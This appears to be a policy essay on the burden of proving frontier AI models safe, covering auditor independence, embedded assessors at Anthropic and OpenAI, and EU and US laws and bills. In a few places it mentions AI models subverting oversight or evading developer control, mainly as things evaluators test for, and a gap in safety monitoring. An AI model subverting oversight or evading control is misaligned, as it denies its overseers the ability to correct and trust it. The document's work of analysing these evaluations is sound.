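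In October 2026, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Hay and Spier's court could assume the worst about a videotape that a defendant held back, but a reader of the public report can't assume the worst about what was left out, because a company may have good reasons to withhold a passage about security.

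More access hasn't meant more published evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data and let METR state its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. But METR adds that much of this evidence could be read in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Outside experts would be most useful when the evidence is this hard to interpret, but they had to rely on METR's judgment.

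In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues against this kind of reliance, complaining that companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

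Some evidence will still be too dangerous or too valuable to publish. A reviewer can instead give the full version to someone with the power to act on it. If it goes to the company's own board, though, acting on it might mean giving up revenue.

### What an auditor's opinion can mean

Statements like METR's would be easier to interpret if they used accountants' two standard levels of assurance. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, an accountant who gives *reasonable assurance* has done enough testing to say with high confidence, though not certainty, that a claim is right in all material respects. An accountant who gives *limited assurance* has done less work, often mostly asking questions and making comparisons, and says only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is materially wrong. American public companies get reasonable assurance on their annual accounts and something like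 limited assurance on their quarterly ones.

For AI, the difference between reasonable and limited assurance is close to the difference between showing that a model is safe and failing to find that it's dangerous. METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal report and called the review "relatively lightweight", so it could have provided limited assurance at most. It didn't quite provide even that, because METR found serious problems with the argument. The November review had a much stronger basis.

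Accountants who can't get enough evidence can also refuse to give an opinion and explain why, much as Apollo Research did with Opus 4.6. Such a refusal should count against a developer that carries the burden of proof.

An opinion also covers only what the auditor examined. METR's reviews of the August report dealt with misalignment and automated research. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in the section on weapons, where Anthropic revealed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, a gap that affected 133 million chats. A reviewer who read that the filters existed and did well in tests could have approved the argument without discovering that they were off for those conversations. To catch this, a reviewer has to inspect the systems in use.

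Outside reviewers of AI systems also have no equivalent of accounting rules. Two accountants can disagree about whether a company has valued its inventory correctly, but they start from the same definition of the right answer. Nobody has defined a "low" risk of misalignment in that way.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy for lenient auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less.

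Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But evaluators can also lack independence for non-financial reasons. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

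The point about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. METR's record on independence is better than its social ties might suggest. It accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about the 2025 pilot and again in May, October and November of 2026, but one would expect that from either a fair reviewer of acceptable models or a friendly one. Its public criticism of the survey, the monitoring and the threshold is better evidence of independence, because a reviewer trying to please Anthropic would probably have left it out.

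### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, both companies agreed to let outside reviewers work inside them, and both pledged under a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for embedding reviewers. Reviewers used to test a finished model shortly before release, but a model can do serious damage inside the company long before that. The risk also depends on the company's controls and its response to warning signs, which nobody can judge from the finished model.

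In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced four assessors, each with a defined task.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
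| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks across the company | Six people with employee-like access | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert oversight | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Redactions, and OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Models and records from that run | Redactions and possible delays |
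| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks with a few models, selected tests and past transcripts | Redactions, and no results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Researchers placed inside OpenAI | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there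 are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the program fell short of Altman's promise.

OpenAI's narrower tasks have the advantage that a reviewer can find evidence against a specific claim much more easily than against a rating of "low". Apollo, for example, will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting oversight and that models haven't attempted it during internal use. Using several assessors also makes the public less dependent on the judgment and social ties of one group.

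The limits on publication are a bigger problem. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard was off for a month, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which would at least alert readers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe such limits essential to the agreement.

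Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though unreleased models were involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people overseeing the company should learn of a problem even if outsiders don't.

The financial terms vary too. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz considers Goodfire closer to a contractor because its work mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests some independence, but accountants would worry about an auditor that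 its client might one day buy.

### Should auditors judge benefits?

Almost all outside reviews of developers' cases concern risk. If a developer justifies a deployment by its benefits, someone should check those too. A developer could win approval by exaggerating how many lives its product saves as easily as by understating the danger, and an auditor who examined only the risk would miss the exaggeration. Drug regulators have long assessed both benefits and risks.

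People who are good at finding deceptive behavior in a model may know little about medicine or economics. Even an expert can't measure how much danger strangers should bear so that users can save time. Cotra expects that if outside scientists had more say, the industry would strike a very different balance between safety and speed, because those scientists could be harmed by a catastrophe and have less to gain from going faster. An auditor's own balance would be just as personal. An auditor allowed to weigh benefits could also excuse a failed safety test by deciding that the product was valuable enough.

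Social ties also matter more here. A reviewer with friends at Anthropic can still count test failures correctly, but will find it much harder to be neutral about whether the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier.

It is reasonable for auditors to check the facts and the honesty of the comparison, and for a decision-maker who answers to the public to weigh the benefits against the risks. Financial auditors similarly check that a company has calculated its profit properly, but don't tell anyone to buy the shares. An AI auditor could check that a claimed medical benefit comes from a proper trial, and that the developer has measured benefits and risks against the same baseline.

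To test the claimed benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, an auditor could check whether rivals adopted a particular safeguard after Anthropic did, and whether Anthropic left out cases where they copied something worse from it. No auditor could establish what those rivals would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

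## Where current AI laws and bills place the burden

No AI law in force in the United States requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. European Union law comes closer to requiring this, but it lets developers choose most of the criteria. Some bills in Congress would bar a developer from selling a model until the developer had satisfied the government, while others would allow the sale unless the government could prove a danger.

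The table compares the main laws and American proposals as of early December 2026. SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER are bills by members of Congress. Anthropic's draft is a bill the company circulated privately in Congress.

| Regime | Who must show what | To what standard | When | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Developer: the remaining risk is acceptable | No figure, and the developer usually judges | Before sale | No sale |
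| EU: most capable general-purpose models | Developer: the risks meet its own criteria | The developer's choice, plus a safety margin | Before release and during use | No release, under the Code of Practice |
| EU: action against such a model | European Commission: there is reason to worry about a major risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" | Usually after release | Release continues |
| California, New York and Illinois | State: the developer broke the rules on disclosure or safety frameworks | Normally a preponderance | After the violation | Release |
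| SAFE | Developer: the model meets government standards | The government's choice | Before internal or public use | Commerce Secretary may block release |
| MONITOR | Developer: the model deserves approval | Enough for the regulator to approve | Before release | No release |
| FRONTIER (July text): audits | Auditor: whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The auditor's professional judgment | At least every six months | Release continues |
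| FRONTIER (July text): emergency orders | Commerce Secretary: there is an imminent catastrophic risk | "Adequate evidence" | At any time | The order lapses |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department: there is an imminent risk of large-scale harm | Enough to persuade a federal judge | Before or after release | Release |
| White House practice | Developer: whatever officials ask for | None in law | Before release | Depends on negotiation |

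### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and another for general-purpose models. A company that sells a high-risk system must design it to eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't set a maximum level. In most cases the company makes this judgment itself, declares that the system complies and starts selling it. A national regulator that later finds the system dangerous can order the company to fix or withdraw it, even if the company followed all the rules.

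These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the stricter duties apply if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. On this question, the developer therefore bears the burden of proof and loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

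A developer with such a model must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The Act doesn't specify how far it must reduce them, so most large developers follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide published in 2025. Under the Code, a developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and divides each risk into measurable levels. It adds a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards, and explains its choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It goes ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

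The developer has the burden of proof under the Code, but it also sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. Suppose a developer decides that its model must not more than double untrained people's success at laboratory tasks. The large laboratory trial with novices gave a best estimate of 1.4 times, but the confidence interval for the core tasks reached 2.62. The model would pass if the developer used the best estimate but fail if it used the top of the interval. The safety margin is supposed to push developers toward using the top of the interval, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

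The AI Office can challenge a developer's choices, demand documents and test the model itself. If its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require more safeguards, and where necessary it can restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore has to justify stepping in, but it doesn't have to prove that a disaster is likely.

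The Code also accepts proof by similarity. A developer must normally use independent evaluators, but can skip this step by showing that its new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. To keep the standard from slowly drifting, the AI Office would have to require the same reference model each time.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same main elements in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The American Enterprise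 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that all three states have now enacted their laws, although New York's doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

These laws mostly create a burden of production. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better laws later. It relies on developers, which have most of the expertise, to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and it lets government bodies check what they disclose.

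A weakness of California's law is that developers decide what to promise in their own frameworks. Suppose one company's framework rules out releasing any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon, while another's commits it only to "consider" such results. If both release a model that triples the chance, California could sue the first company for breaking its own framework, but probably not the second. The law could therefore punish a company for making the stricter promise, unless the state also sets minimum requirements for what a framework must contain.

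New York nearly had a limit on risk as well. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced the ban with disclosure rules close to California's.

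The original wording would have affected the burden of proof less than it seems, because the developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was reasonable, and the state's attorney general would have had to prove in court that it wasn't. But the ban would have given the attorney general something to enforce besides the developer's own promises. It would also have let both sides argue about benefits, since a risk is easier to call reasonable if people gain a lot from taking it.

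Congress could still override these laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Conservatives as well as safety groups resisted the proposal. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, calling the idea a "non-starter". None of the three main bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

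### Testing or approval before release

In a September 2026 letter, a coalition of advocacy groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent evaluation of models before deployment. The coalition argued that technology companies had repeatedly shown they couldn't be trusted to write their own safety rules. Two of the bills that followed would largely meet these demands.

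Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in November. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, put the burden on developers, saying they "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the discussion draft of SAFE, under which government evaluators inside each company would test models before the company used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body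 in the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company's models became more capable and require human oversight of AI research.

SAFE separates the burden of production from the burden of proof. The developer would have to meet the standard, but government staff would do much of the testing. This would keep the developer's profit motive from influencing the evidence. Taxpayers would pay for much of the work, however, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

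Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three bills but criticize its timing. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. A developer that releases a model every three months would release six in that time.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would test the models. The bill is the closest of the proposals to modern drug law, because it keeps unevaluated models off the market.

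When AI models must be tested before release, who bears the burden of proof depends on what happens if the testers run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed federal framework on these grounds. The framework would make CAISI's evaluation mandatory, but CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. An understaffed agency would then let models through by default, much as American drug law let drugs through before 1962. Without a deadline, an understaffed agency would hold up good models, as the Environmental Protection Agency has done with new chemicals. Either way, legislators need to fund the testing as well as require it.

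Three senators have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In September the negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. A duty to design for a goal is easier to meet than a duty to achieve it, so the power to block models would matter more than the duty of care.

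### Making the government prove danger

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company uses only internally. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The Secretary would need to make a written finding to replace it with a 90-day final order, and a new finding to renew the final order.

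The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The Secretary would therefore have the burden of proof, but could stop the model before meeting it. Each order expires automatically, so the developer would no longer be bound by it if the Secretary did nothing more.

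The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a risk can be imminent even if an accident isn't about to happen. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A system with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people might meet both definitions on the day of its release, if a court agreed that 1 in 1,000 is material.

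Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, uses similar figures but a different procedure. The government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

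The Commerce Department would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that no other federal agency could suspend a model's development or use. The death and damage thresholds only limit when the government may block a model, and California's law and FRONTIER use much the same ones, so TechSpot's joke that killing 49 people apparently isn't a problem is a little unfair.

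A judge who gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning would seldom block anything. The assistant from the earlier cost-benefit analysis brings its users $5 billion a year but might enable a disaster that kills a million people. Stopping it for 45 days would cost users about $600 million. At $10 million a life, the pause would be worthwhile if the chance of the disaster during those 45 days were above about 1 in 16,000, a chance nobody would call imminent.

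Safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic described its proposals as "sensible policies" that it had promoted since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company later said it would revise the bill.

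Hashim's comparison with the present is plausible. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models after an export-control directive, although no judge had first decided that they were dangerous. Anthropic's draft would not let the government act just because nobody could rule out a danger, yet Anthropic itself put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it couldn't rule one out.

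But there is a reasonable case for involving a judge early. Under FRONTIER's July text, the Secretary who issued an order would also decide whether it was justified. No court could review a provisional order unless the developer raised a constitutional claim, so an official with a grudge could keep a company's model off the market for weeks. Courts could review a final order but overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. FRONTIER would also have stopped every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so Hashim's complaint partly applies to FRONTIER too.

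A compromise would let the Secretary stop a model immediately but require a judge's approval within a week or two. The developer would lose a little revenue if the Secretary was wrong, and the public wouldn't rely on a court acting before the harm occurred.

### Would licensing end open-weight releases?

Critics of licensing argue that no developer could get approval to publish a powerful model's weights, because developers can't control what people do with a model after publishing it. Opponents of California's vetoed 2024 bill objected similarly to its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

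The objection is probably right for the most capable models. In the earlier example with 100 attackers a year, a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the added yearly risk would allow the closed model (about 1 in 10,000) but not the open one (almost 1 in 100). The open model would fail because it is more dangerous, not because the licensing system is biased. A less capable open model could still pass.

Emergency powers are a poor substitute when a developer releases a model's weights. FRONTIER's July text would extend an order to modified copies of a model, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. The bill treats the release of an existing model's weights as a significant change, so the developer would have to publish its risk assessment by the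 time of release. The government would get some warning only if the developer published the assessment well before the weights.

The better argument against licensing open models is that it might achieve little. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, and an American license requirement wouldn't stop someone from downloading one from a server abroad. Most of the burden would fall on American developers, while attackers would switch to a slightly weaker model. The argument is weaker when an American model would be the first open one with a particular dangerous ability.

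### What the White House does now

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on federal reviews of new frontier models. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the order gave the government 30 days of access to certain models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. The order expressly rejected mandatory licensing or advance approval, and Roll Call described the reviews as voluntary.

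In practice, the government soon seemed to be approving releases anyway. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI's announcement that, at the government's request, it would start with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make this practice law.

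OpenAI in effect had the burden of proof, because the release of GPT-5.6 was restricted until officials agreed to a wider one, and the government did not have to prove that the model was dangerous. But neither OpenAI's announcement nor Altman's post named a test the model had to pass. Without a public standard, a developer can't know what evidence to prepare, and outsiders can't tell whether safety tests or something else persuaded officials. An official could also be more lenient with a company that the administration liked. MONITOR would at least give Congress a chance to set the rules.

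On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. TechSpot noted that the president's "morally binding" pact relies largely on the companies policing themselves. On December 3, the White House said the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

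The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due. During that month, they can check whether a company follows its own policies but not whether those policies are good enough. METR's reviews of Anthropic have shown that an outside reviewer can find real weaknesses without common standards. But a company that ignores its auditor's findings or misses the deadline won't break any law. The accord gives companies another way to produce evidence but doesn't make release depend on it.

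### Does any law require proof that benefits exceed risks?

The European and state laws require a developer to explain how it controls its risks, but not to show that anyone benefits. FRONTIER's July text is the clearest exception. It would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed auditor. The auditor would assess whether the developer had reduced the risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this test the benchmark for the audits.

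The bill requires the auditor to consider both the probability and the size of the benefits and risks, as in a cost-benefit analysis. But the auditor counts all of a model's expected benefits and only its catastrophic risks. Suppose a medical assistant saves 1,000 lives a year but gives fatal advice to 3,000 other people, one at a time. Because no single incident kills more than 50 people, none of those deaths count against the assistant, and it passes the audit. A court might still make the developer pay damages, but the audit would be misleading.

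The baseline for comparison is also unclear. When auditors assess risk, they would ignore information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source was also an AI model. A developer therefore usually couldn't excuse its model's dangerous answers by showing that a rival's model gives similar ones. The bill has no matching rule for benefits, so an auditor could measure risks and benefits against different baselines.

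A model that failed the benchmark could also stay on sale. The auditor would recommend fixes, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. The auditor would give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill provides fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing the auditor access or failing to submit reports, but none for failing the benchmark. Later regulations could, however, require some fixes. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then have the burden of justifying an order.

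The auditor might have a heavier burden than the developer. If a model it had verified turned out not to meet the benchmark, the auditor would lose its license unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to carry out. This gives auditors a good reason to be thorough, but it could also lead them to recommend every precaution they can think of, which would make it harder to see which ones matter.

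Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The federal government once had a stricter rule for its own use of AI. Under the White House memo of March 2024, agencies were not to use a system if its expected benefits didn't outweigh its risks.
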